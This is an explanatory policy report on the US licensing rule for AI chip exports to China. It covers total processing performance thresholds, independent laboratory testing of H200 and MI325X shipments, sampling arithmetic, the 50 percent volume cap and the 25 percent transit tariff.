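# Independent testing and volume caps in AI chip export controls

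## AI chip export licenses and how chip performance is measured

The United States restricts sales of its most powerful computer chips to China, especially those used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since January 2026 the US government has been willing to license some of these sales under two controls. The first is independent testing, in which a US laboratory with no stake in the sale checks before each shipment leaves the country that the chips are no more powerful than the seller declared. The second is a volume cap, which limits how many chips, or how much computing power, may go to a particular country, customer or use. Under this policy, exports of a chip to China may not exceed half the quantity of that chip that US customers have received. The policy centers on the H200, an AI chip designed by the US company Nvidia, which has since released two faster generations,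 Blackwell and Rubin. As of early December 2026 the licensing policy is still in place, but Nvidia has stopped using it. The Indian Express, in *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*, reported that interim chief executive Colette Kress told investors on November 17 that the company had no current plans for further shipments.

Arguments about chip sales often confuse two aims. One is to prevent diversion, in which a chip reaches a user, place or use that its license does not allow. The other is to limit capability transfer, the gain in AI ability that a foreign buyer gets from the chips, lawfully or not. For example, a laboratory could certify a shipment of H200s from a seller well under its volume cap, and the buyer, a cloud company in Shanghai, could still secretly resell the chips to a military institute. That would be diversion, and neither the test nor the cap would prevent it. If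 the company instead kept every chip and trained a model that rivaled the best American ones, there would be capability transfer without diversion. Volume caps address only capability transfer. Testing also mostly addresses capability transfer, by keeping stronger chips from being exported under a weaker chip's license, but it cannot control what happens to a chip after export.

Whether it matters more to screen customers or to limit total sales depends on the purpose of the controls. The first controls on AI chips came in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. BIS justified them on military grounds, writing that China was devoting heavy resources to modernizing its armed forces, partly through "military-civil fusion", a strategy of putting civilian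 technology to military use. If the goal is to keep chips from China's military, a well-screened sale to an online retailer does little harm. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes a broader goal of hindering China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale, which takes enormous numbers of chips. Screening customers does little to serve that goal, which depends on limiting the total number of chips China gets.

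### What a license is, and how officials review one

An export license is a government's permission to send a specific item to a specific recipient for a stated use. BIS keeps a list of the items that need one and gives each type a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. BIS created this category in October 2022, along with a license requirement for China, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*.

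Companies can export a chip that requires a license if officials approve their application, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless there is an exceptional reason to approve, and companies often do not apply. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its facts with no presumption against it, though they may still refuse.

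For some years, the US almost automatically denied licenses to export AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the original rule, set a presumption of denial for Macau and for countries under US arms embargoes, including China. It set a presumption of approval for most other destinations, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company was in Macau or one of those countries.

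The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), hereafter the January 2026 rule, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for a narrow set of transactions. The chips must be exported from the United States to end users located in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to shipments from third countries, transfers between companies inside China, and chips for Chinese companies' data centers abroad. For example, a firm in Hangzhou can ask for H200s to install in Hangzhou, but the old policy applies if it wants them in Singapore. BIS expected the change to add only about 100 license applications a year, but each one can cover a great many chips.

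All of this is agency policy, which BIS can change without a vote in Congress. Some lawmakers want to end that. One bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block licenses for countries such as China, according to *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, a December 2026 opinion piece in The Business Times.

### Total processing performance

Whether a chip needs a license, and whether it qualifies for the gentler review, depends first of all on a score that BIS calls total processing performance (TPP). Most of the work in an AI model consists of one small step that the chip repeats trillions of times: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. How fast a chip gets through these steps depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. With 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, it can typically do twice as many steps per second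 as with 16-bit numbers. A raw speed figure therefore means little until one knows the number format, and TPP corrects for this by multiplying the two together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, summed over all the processing units on the chip. The formula doubles this figure because manufacturers' data sheets count each step as two operations. In practice, one can instead multiply the operations per second on the data sheet by the number of bits.

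The H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. Using 8-bit operations gives the same result, since the chip performs 1,979 trillion of those per second and 1,979 × 8 is also 15,832. Nvidia's data sheets often list speeds twice as high, which assume the chip can skip zeros in the data. BIS counts the speed without this skipping.

### Chips that Nvidia designed to fit under the line

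Much of the history of these controls consists of BIS setting thresholds and chips appearing just below them. In October 2022, BIS set a performance threshold of 4,800 to cover Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and anything more powerful. The A100 runs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives a score of 4,992. But the license requirement applied only if a chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, so a designer could avoid it by keeping a chip below either threshold.

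Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed below the export rule's threshold for the speed of links between chips. The A800 was an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. The H800 was a version of the much more powerful H100, with link speed cut from 900 to 400 GB/s and processing power unchanged. Chinese companies legally bought both.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test, so that a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to put a chip in the strictest category. It also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, to keep buyers from getting the same computing power by combining more small chips. The license requirement now starts at a TPP of 2,400 for most data center chips and at 1,600 for those with a performance density of 3.2 or more.

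Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9, which put it below both thresholds, the first by 32 points. Nvidia greatly reduced the chip's processing power but kept very fast memory, which none of the thresholds covered. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025), a guide to the controls, recounts that the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. By then, Washington was regulating the H20 by direct decision, since the chip was below every published threshold.

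The next candidate was the B30A, a China-only version of Blackwell, but President Trump declined to allow it. On December 8, 2025, however, he announced that approved customers in China could buy the older H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. McGuire called the H200 the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for export to China. Its TPP is 6.7 times that of the H20.

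### The January 2026 rule and its conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the announcement into regulation five weeks later, effective January 15, 2026. In the press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. That argument is as much about commerce as security, and it differs considerably from the reasoning of 2022.

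To qualify for case-by-case review, an applicant must certify the following:

- how many units of the chip it has shipped to US customers, and the chip's specifications, with an explanation of any change since launch;
- that US supply is sufficient, so that the exports will not delay US orders or take factory capacity away from chips for US users;
- that the total TPP going to China and Macau will be at most 50 percent of the total TPP of the same product shipped to US customers;
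- that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons purposes, or for blacklisted parties, and that no such party will get remote access;
- what know-your-customer checks the buyer runs, meaning how it finds out who its own users are and who owns them;
- which customers in, or with parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran and five other places will rent the chips remotely;
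- that a buyer offering cloud services will not pass on model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model) to undisclosed users, or give barred parties remote access to what it trains;
- what physical security protects the chips at the buyer's site;
- that a qualified independent laboratory will review every shipment in the United States before export.

If an applicant omits the certification or does not commit to supplying it before export, the presumption of denial applies. The law firm Covington (2026) explains the same conditions in plain language. A sale also needs Chinese approval, and Covington notes that Chinese officials had reportedly told companies they would not approve H200 imports outside special cases such as university research.

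Five of the nine conditions concern who ends up using the chips, and for these BIS depends heavily on what the seller and its Chinese customer choose to report. It has said it will routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it finds appropriate. Testing and the 50 percent ceiling instead rely on numbers that someone can measure or count in the United States without the buyer's cooperation.

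The buyers also gave feedback on the terms. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) describes a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. According to the summary, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for the sales in early 2026, Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, and Teter relayed their position to US agencies on a call. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits.

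### The two limits

To be eligible, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

The H200 reaches about three quarters of each limit, but the MI325X comes much closer to the performance limit. It runs roughly 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 1,307.4 × 16 is about 20,918, which is 82 points, or 0.4 percent, below the limit of 21,000. BIS did not explain why it chose 21,000, but the small margin strongly suggests that someone set the limit to fit AMD's chip. The rule is therefore looser than its usual description as an "H200 rule" implies, because it allows a chip a third more powerful than the H200.

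The second limit is on total DRAM bandwidth. DRAM is the working memory that holds the model and the data a chip is processing, and total DRAM bandwidth is how many gigabytes per second the chip can exchange with it. BIS counts both the fast memory in the same package as the processor and any slower memory outside it. Memory that a chip reaches over its links to other chips can count as link bandwidth instead, but the manufacturer must count every memory connection in one category or the other.

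Memory speed, or bandwidth, matters most when a finished model is answering questions. A language model writes its reply one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read essentially all the model's weights. If the weights occupy 70 gigabytes, an H200, at 4,800 GB/s, can read them about 69 times per second, so a single user can get at most about 69 pieces of text per second. The limit for an H20, at 4,000 GB/s, is about 57. The H200 has almost seven times the processing power but is only a fifth faster on this task, because both processors spend most of their time waiting for data. Real services reduce this effect by handling many users in one pass, and reading in a long document does depend on processing power. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes the same general distinction between training,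 which processing power usually limits, and running a model, which memory bandwidth usually limits.

That is why the H20 was so useful to Chinese companies while complying with every rule in force, and it is a good reason for BIS to have added a memory limit in 2026. The table compares the main chips in the debate on both numbers.

| Chip | TPP (must be below 21,000) | Total DRAM bandwidth in GB/s (must be below 6,500) | Under both limits? | On sale in the US in January 2026? |
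|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B30A | about 30,000 | 4,000 | No (TPP) | No |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No (both) | Yes |

The B30A's figures are approximate because Nvidia never put it on the market. Its memory is slower than the H200's, and it fails only on TPP, because of how the score treats 4-bit numbers. Blackwell chips such as the B30A can calculate with 4-bit numbers, while the H200's generation, Hopper, cannot. According to the Institute for Progress, the top Blackwell chip is three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so its TPP is one and a half times as high in the shorter format. BIS counts the highest score a chip can reach, so the B30A fails even though it would score about 20,000 and pass with 8-bit numbers. The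 institute also found that, as of late 2025, leading AI companies did most of their training with 8-bit or longer numbers, so the official score overstated the gap between the B30A and the H200 for that kind of work.

### Why the chip must already be on sale in the United States

According to the summary of the January 2026 rule, an eligible chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. Without this condition, Nvidia could presumably design a new chip that qualified by falling just under the limits of 21,000 and 6,500.

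BIS did not explain why a chip must also be sold in the United States, but the A800, the H800 and the H20 suggest a reason. A company designing a chip only for China can stay within the limits and maximize any performance they don't cover. Customers in the United States can buy better chips, so few would want one whose performance had been deliberately reduced. The requirement to explain any change in specifications since launch addresses a related tactic, in which a company changes the chip but keeps the product name.

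The volume cap also blocks exports of chips designed only for China. Exports of a product to China may reach half of the computing power that US customers have received in that product, so a chip with no US customers has an allowance of zero.

The requirement that US sales began before January 2026 appears only in the rule's summary, which explains the regulation but is not law. The binding text requires applicants to state how many units have already gone to US customers, but it does not say when those sales must have begun. Covington lists commercial availability in the United States among the things applicants must certify, also without a date. A chip launched in late 2026, for example, that sold widely in the United States and stayed under both limits would be outside the rule as BIS summarized it but arguably inside the rule as enacted. Licensing officers would have to decide, and they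 could refuse either way because case-by-case review gives them broad discretion.

### What the two numbers leave out

The largest omission is a limit on the speed of the links between chips. Developers train large models on thousands of chips, which constantly exchange partial results and sit idle while they wait for one another. In 2022, BIS made link speed half of its definition of a controlled chip. In 2026 an applicant has to declare the "interconnect bandwidth", and the laboratory has to confirm it, but there is no upper limit. The H200, which Chinese companies may now license, has links of 900 GB/s. That is more than twice the speed of the H800's links, which Nvidia had slowed down to get that chip past the controls.

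Applicants also declare memory capacity, and the laboratory confirms it. BIS sets no maximum, although capacity limits how large a model a single chip can hold.

TPP is also a theoretical peak, and chips differ in how much of that peak they deliver. The Institute for Progress puts the H200's processing power about 32 percent above that of Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese AI chip when Trump cleared the H200. The H200 uses the same processor as the H100, so the 910C should in theory reach about three quarters of the H100's performance. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek measured 60 percent, according to McGuire. The institute attributes part of the gap to unreliable software and says the gap gets worse in large clusters. A TPP limit therefore allows more usable power in an Nvidia chip than in a Huawei chip with the same score.

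The Institute for Progress argues that per-chip performance is a poor measure of strategic advantage where buyers can link chips into similar networks, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. It compares performance per dollar instead. By its estimate, the H200 delivers about 70 percent of the training performance per dollar of the B300, the strongest Blackwell chip, with 8-bit numbers, and a Chinese company could build a training cluster equal to an American one for about 50 percent more money. Blackwell's advantage grows as developers learn to train with 4-bit numbers, so the gap has probably widened since the estimate was made in December 2025. Extra chips also need more electricity and space, but a rich company or a determined government can afford to pay 50 percent more. At the time of the estimate, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters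 still ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200.

A limit on each chip cannot address this, because a buyer can always add more chips. Only a limit on the total can, and TPP works well for this because it can be added up across any number of processors. The 50 percent ceiling uses aggregate TPP, as does the rule on remote access to AI chips that BIS introduced on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies to data centers that provide companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries with more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H200s at 15,832 TPP each.

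## Independent laboratory testing before export

BIS uses a chip's processing power and memory speed as one basis for deciding whether to consider a license, and it gets those figures from the company that wants to sell the chip. Paragraph (dd) of the January 2026 rule therefore requires an independent laboratory to check the figures before each shipment leaves.

### From the application to the certificate

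The applicant first declares the chip's TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (the combined speed of its connections to other chips and to the rest of the computer), in-package memory capacity, and power draw at full speed.

BIS can make its decision before the laboratory has tested any chips. An applicant can get case-by-case review by promising to file the certification later, as long as it does so before export. For example, BIS could approve a sale of 10,000 chips in March, and the laboratory might not receive any of them until June.

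In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the laboratory may test a representative sample of its own choosing instead of every chip. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026), a summary by lawyers at Covington, describes the requirement slightly differently, as giving the laboratory either all of the chips or a representative subset. The difference matters because an exporter who picks the subset can leave out any chip that would fail. The binding text requires a laboratory to review "every shipment" but does not mention sampling, so it does not settle who picks the sample.

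The laboratory then has to confirm that TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory in the package are at or below the figures in the application. It does not have to do this for power consumption, the fifth figure, although it must also certify more generally that the application describes the chips accurately. The words "at or below" mean that BIS is concerned only with chips that are better than declared and leaves buyers to deal with slower ones.

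If the chips pass, the laboratory gives a certificate to the exporter, who files it with BIS through the agency's online system. BIS does not have to approve the certificate or reply before the chips leave.

BIS wrote no procedure for a failed test. The exporter cannot ship without a certificate, but nothing in paragraph (dd) obliges the laboratory to tell BIS about the failure or stops the exporter from taking the same chips to a second laboratory. BIS could easily fix this by having laboratories send it every result directly.

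### Who may act as the laboratory

A qualifying laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo may control it. The laboratory may not have a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, or benefit from the export beyond its testing fee. It also needs enough expertise to check the figures.

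The exporter picks a laboratory that it believes meets the criteria and gives BIS the laboratory's name and address before export. BIS does not approve laboratories in advance. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio equipment in the United States, is stricter and accepts certification tests only from laboratories that an outside body has accredited.

BIS relies instead on its power to disqualify a laboratory afterwards, which it can do at any time and for any reason by writing to the exporter or posting a notice on its website. Every exporter that uses the laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it tells BIS it has chosen another. The threat of disqualification is serious for a laboratory's business, but BIS can act on it only if it learns that something is wrong, and the only document it is sure to receive is a certificate for chips that passed.

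The rule's independence requirement is also narrower than BIS's explanation of it. BIS wrote that testing laboratories must be free from any ties to manufacturers or suppliers, and that their results are therefore credible. The binding text only bars them from having a stake in a party to the transaction. If a server company exports the chips, the chipmaker may not be a party, so a laboratory that does a lot of other work for Nvidia would arguably still qualify.

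### How a laboratory could measure the four figures

TPP is the hardest of the four to test because it is a theoretical peak. BIS defines it by what the circuits could do if all of them were busy in every clock cycle. A laboratory can calculate that from the design. The H200, for example, has 528 multiply-and-add circuits, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. Each can perform 1,024 16-bit operations per clock cycle, and Nvidia's official peak corresponds to 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 989 trillion operations per second, which matches the data sheet to within rounding.

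The laboratory can instead run a benchmark, in which it times the chip multiplying very large tables of numbers and divides the number of operations by the seconds taken. The result will be lower than the peak, because some circuits are always waiting for data and because a chip slows its clock when it gets hot or reaches its power limit.

A benchmark can prove that a chip is too fast but not that it is slow enough, because the chip may run below its peak speed during the test. If an applicant declares a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and the laboratory measures 1,100 trillion, the declaration is false. If the laboratory measures 890 trillion, the chip might be reaching 90 percent of the declared peak, or 85 percent of a peak of 1,050 trillion. To determine which, the laboratory needs the chip's design figures, which come from the manufacturer.

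The uncertainty in benchmark results doesn't matter for the H200, which is well under the TPP limit, but it does for AMD's MI325X, whose published peak is only just under it. No benchmark is precise enough to show whether the MI325X is under the limit. AMD's published peak assumes a clock speed of 2,100 megahertz, and at 2,109 megahertz the chip would exceed the limit.

A laboratory can avoid much of the difficulty by buying an H200 from an American reseller and running the same program on it and on the chips in the shipment. The comparison will reveal any shipped chips that are substantially faster. A reference chip is always available because the January 2026 rule covers only chips already on sale in the United States.

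The other three figures are easier to measure. To measure memory bandwidth, the laboratory times how long it takes to copy large blocks of data. The result is again somewhat below the peak, which is the number of data lines between processor and memory multiplied by the speed of each. The H200 has 6,144 lines, each carrying 6.25 billion bits per second, for a peak of 4,800 gigabytes per second (GB/s). To measure memory capacity, the laboratory fills the memory with a known pattern and reads it back.

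Testing interconnect bandwidth requires at least two chips, one at each end of the link. BIS counts traffic in both directions over all of a chip's connections, including the one to the host computer. An H200 has 900 GB/s of links to other chips and 128 GB/s to the host, so the applicant should declare about 1,028 GB/s. A laboratory that tested only the chip-to-chip links would measure 900 GB/s or less and pass the chip without checking its total bandwidth.

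### Limits that someone could remove later

A single test shows how a chip performs on that day, but whether it will perform the same way a year later depends on how the manufacturer set the chip's limits.

Some limits are physical. The processor in the H200 has 576 tensor cores, of which Nvidia enables 528, partly because manufacturing defects leave many chips with a few faulty cores. Manufacturers typically disable circuits like these by burning out tiny fuses at the factory, and there is no practical way to restore them. Even if a buyer restored all the cores, the chip's TPP would rise to about 17,270, still well under 21,000.

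Other limits are set in firmware, the low-level software stored on the device, which commonly controls the maximum clock speed and power. Anyone who can install new firmware can change these limits. Nvidia's chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has cryptographically signed, so a buyer would need Nvidia's help, a stolen key or a security flaw to change them.

Nvidia has had trouble with this kind of limit before. In 2021 it sold the RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia said the card's software, firmware and chip checked one another so that nobody could remove the limiter. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test version of its software without it. In 2022 NiceHash, a mining company, released a program that removed the limiter from most affected cards.

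A dishonest manufacturer could also write firmware that recognizes the test. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls while they ran. A laboratory can defend against this by inspecting the hardware as well as running programs on it. For example, Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has two large processor dies and the H200 has one, so a technician who removes the heat sink can tell them apart whatever the firmware reports.

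BIS does not require the laboratory to record the firmware version, look for removable performance limits or open the chip package. These omissions are not very worrying for the H200, because Nvidia sells the same chip to American customers at full speed and has not slowed it down for China. They would matter much more if BIS started approving chips that manufacturers had deliberately limited.

### How many chips the laboratory needs to test

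BIS set no minimum sample size. The arithmetic is simple enough that it could have done so. If a fraction *p* of the chips in a large shipment is bad, the chance that one randomly chosen chip is good is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* chosen chips are all good is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of catching at least one bad chip is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To be 95 percent sure of catching at least one bad chip, the laboratory needs to test 299 chips if 1 percent are bad and 2,995 if 0.1 percent are. The required sample size is approximately 3 divided by *p*, the fraction of chips that are bad. The table gives the chance of catching at least one bad chip for several sample sizes, starting with eight, the number of H200s in a typical server.

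| Chips tested | 10 percent bad | 1 percent bad | 0.1 percent bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% | 5% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

Once a shipment is much larger than the sample, its size barely affects how informative the sample is. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that US licenses allow the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent up to 100,000 chips each. A random sample of 300 would be about as informative for 100,000 chips as for 10,000.

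A laboratory looking for extra computing power can test far fewer than 3,000 chips because it does not need to find very rare bad ones. If an exporter hides B200s, with a TPP of 36,000, among H200s, each swap adds about 20,000 TPP, so replacing one chip in a thousand raises the shipment's total computing power by only 0.13 percent. To raise it by 10 percent, the exporter would have to replace nearly 8 percent of the chips, and a random sample of 37 would include at least one B200 95 percent of the time. If the applicant has understated the performance of the whole model, every chip is bad and testing one is enough.

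These figures hold only if the laboratory recognizes every bad chip it tests and the sample is truly random. A laboratory that recognizes only half of the bad chips needs to test twice as many. Random sampling is easy to get wrong because H200s usually come on boards of eight, and a laboratory may be tempted to test whole boards. In a shipment of 10,000 chips with 100 bad ones packed together on 13 boards, testing 300 chips picked at random would catch the problem about 95 percent of the time. Testing 38 boards picked at random, or 304 chips, would catch it only about a third of the time.

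In the worst case, the exporter knows in advance which boxes the laboratory will open, and the sample size is irrelevant. Who picks the sample matters more than its size, and BIS should have put the laboratory's right to choose in the binding text.

### What a passing result leaves open

*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the rule's safeguards are "almost entirely unenforceable". That argument is strong for the conditions that apply inside China but much weaker for testing, which happens before export and in a place where US officials can inspect the chips themselves. Testing can stop a seller from sending a faster chip under the H200's name, or a modified H200 that is better than the one in the application.

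Laboratory testing cannot show who will use the chips, or where. In November 2026, Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reported on a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a Chinese company that the Commerce Department had cleared to buy H200s. Reporters found no apparent activity at its listed address, and two analysts suspected that it was a front. Even if it is, the chips it buys could all match their specifications.

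The test also does not help BIS track a chip after delivery. Nvidia has developed software that reports which country a chip is operating in, but it appears limited to Blackwell-class chips, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that the H200 has no kill switch either. The laboratory could help a little by recording the serial number of every chip in the shipment, which BIS does not ask it to do. Investigators who later found an H200 in the wrong place could then work out which licensed sale it came from.

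BIS also set no rules for the period between testing and export. The laboratory does not have to seal the boxes, and the shipment does not have to leave by a deadline, so someone could swap the chips after the laboratory signs the certificate.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has described the test as broader than it is. It wrote in its press release that independent testing would verify the product's "performance and security", but the binding text names only performance figures. The text does not require the laboratory to look for security flaws, confirm that the firmware is genuine, or check for hidden functions. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler was closer to the text when he testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He told lawmakers that the chips had to meet strict national security requirements, including whether they perform to their specifications, according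 to *엔비디아 H200 중국 출하 시작…미 정부 “매우 적은 양”* in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun.

The lack of a security check also matters to the buyers. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) cited Reuters reporting that Chinese officials worried that the chips could be tampered with while in the United States. A certificate of processing speed does not address that concern, and it comes from an American laboratory that the American seller hired.

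### The public record on testing

As of early December 2026, neither BIS nor Nvidia appears to have published the name of a testing laboratory, a sample size, a result, a fee or the time a test takes. BIS expected a "minimal increase" in the burden on exporters from filing the certificate that reports laboratory results, but it gave no estimate for the testing itself.

Testing has presumably taken place. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) reported in February that Nvidia's first H200 license required inspection in the United States. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the third quarter. If Nvidia and BIS followed the rule, a laboratory reviewed every H200 shipment included in that figure, but outsiders cannot tell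 how many chips it tested or whether any failed.

It is unclear whether testing delayed exports. Nvidia got its first license in February, and Kessler confirmed in July that exports had begun. Chinese officials withheld approval for much of that time, and testing is also a way to bring the chips into the United States and collect a tariff on them. Nobody has published the dates needed to tell what caused the delay.

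### Who should choose and pay the tester

Under the rule, the exporter chooses the laboratory and pays it. BIS tried to protect the laboratory's independence by banning ownership ties, but even without such ties, a laboratory that wants to be hired again has a reason to please its customer. Because Nvidia is the main seller of eligible chips, a laboratory that displeased it could lose most of this business.

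Good experimental evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that required certain polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. As with chips, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial with 473 of these factories. In the trial, 233 factories got a new system and the rest kept the old one.

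Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians then repeated a random subset of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories responded to the more honest audits by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the factories that had polluted most.

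Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the problem was the arrangement rather than a few dishonest people. But the researchers changed the assignment, payment and checking together, so the trial cannot show which change had the largest effect.

Chip testing should be less vulnerable to this kind of corruption than pollution auditing. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so an auditor can claim that the air was cleaner on the day of the visit. A chip's design does not change, and anyone can retest it. The H200's specifications are public, and thousands of American customers would notice if they were wrong. Nvidia would risk a great deal by smuggling a few faster chips through a licensed sale. The conflict of interest would matter more for a less familiar chip, or for one close to the limits, such as the MI325X, where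 the laboratory has to use judgment and the seller badly needs a particular result.

The Gujarat model would still be worth copying, at least in part. BIS could keep a list of approved laboratories and assign one to each shipment at random. Random assignment would help less than it did in Gujarat if the list had only two or three laboratories, but exporters could no longer drop a laboratory for being too strict.

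Paying laboratories from a central pool would be harder. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind these controls, bars the government from charging fees in connection with license applications. A BIS-run pool funded by exporters might well violate that ban, so Congress would probably have to provide the money or change the law. Exporters could instead keep paying the laboratory directly, at a rate BIS sets.

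The simplest change would be for BIS to retest a few chips from each shipment itself, without telling the laboratory which ones. This would need engineers, and BIS is short of staff. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, written testimony for the July hearing, Kessler (2026) described enforcement resources as "spread too thin" and asked Congress for 38 more positions to add engineers and technical experts. Retesting would take very few of them, because checking 37 chips per shipment would be enough to expose a laboratory that had let through a meaningful amount of extra computing power.

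## The route through the United States and the 25 percent tariff

TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the H200 for Nvidia in Taiwan. The January 2026 rule requires testing in the United States and keeps the presumption of denial for chips shipped directly from Taiwan. This prevents exporters from having an American laboratory test the chips in Taiwan and then shipping them straight to China. President Trump then put a 25 percent tariff on H200s that enter the United States on their way to another country.

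### One chip's journey

Suppose Nvidia has a license to sell an H200 to a company in Shenzhen for an illustrative price of $27,000. The chip is shipped from Taiwan to the United States, usually on a board with seven others. The importer declares it to US Customs and Border Protection and owes 25 percent of its value, or $6,750. The laboratory tests the shipment, the exporter files the certificate with BIS, and the chip is shipped to China. Chinese authorities then decide whether to let it in. If they refuse, Nvidia still owes the tariff, because it fell due when the chip entered the United States.

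The $6,750 tariff figure holds only if customs officials accept the Chinese buyer's price as the chip's value. They normally use the price in the sale that brings goods into the United States, but there may be no such sale for a chip that is only passing through. A lower declared value would mean a lower tariff.

To keep $27,000 after paying the tariff, Nvidia would have to charge $36,000, because the tariff would rise with the price. In its filing for the quarter that ended in July, Nvidia (2026) wrote that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers and did not expect to. It can afford to absorb the tariff because, across all its products, it keeps about 75 percent of revenue after the cost of making and delivering them. If that holds for the H200, a chip sold for $27,000 costs $6,750 to supply, Nvidia pays another $6,750 in tariff, and it keeps half the price.

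The tariff does little to limit capability transfer, because Chinese companies pay the same price as they would without it and Nvidia still has a good reason to sell to them.

### Which chips owe the tariff

Trump imposed the tariff in Proclamation 11002, published as the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It covers chips in two narrow performance ranges, and products that contain them:

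| | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip in this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range 1 | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 (15,832 and 4,800) |
| Range 2 | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X (20,918 and 6,000) |

Nvidia's much faster Blackwell chips are outside both ranges, so this proclamation imposes no tariff on them. The same is true of the older H100, which has the same processor as the H200 but a memory bandwidth of only about 3,350 GB/s. The H100 is slow enough to qualify for case-by-case review, so an exporter could apparently import it into the United States for testing and send it to China without paying this tariff.

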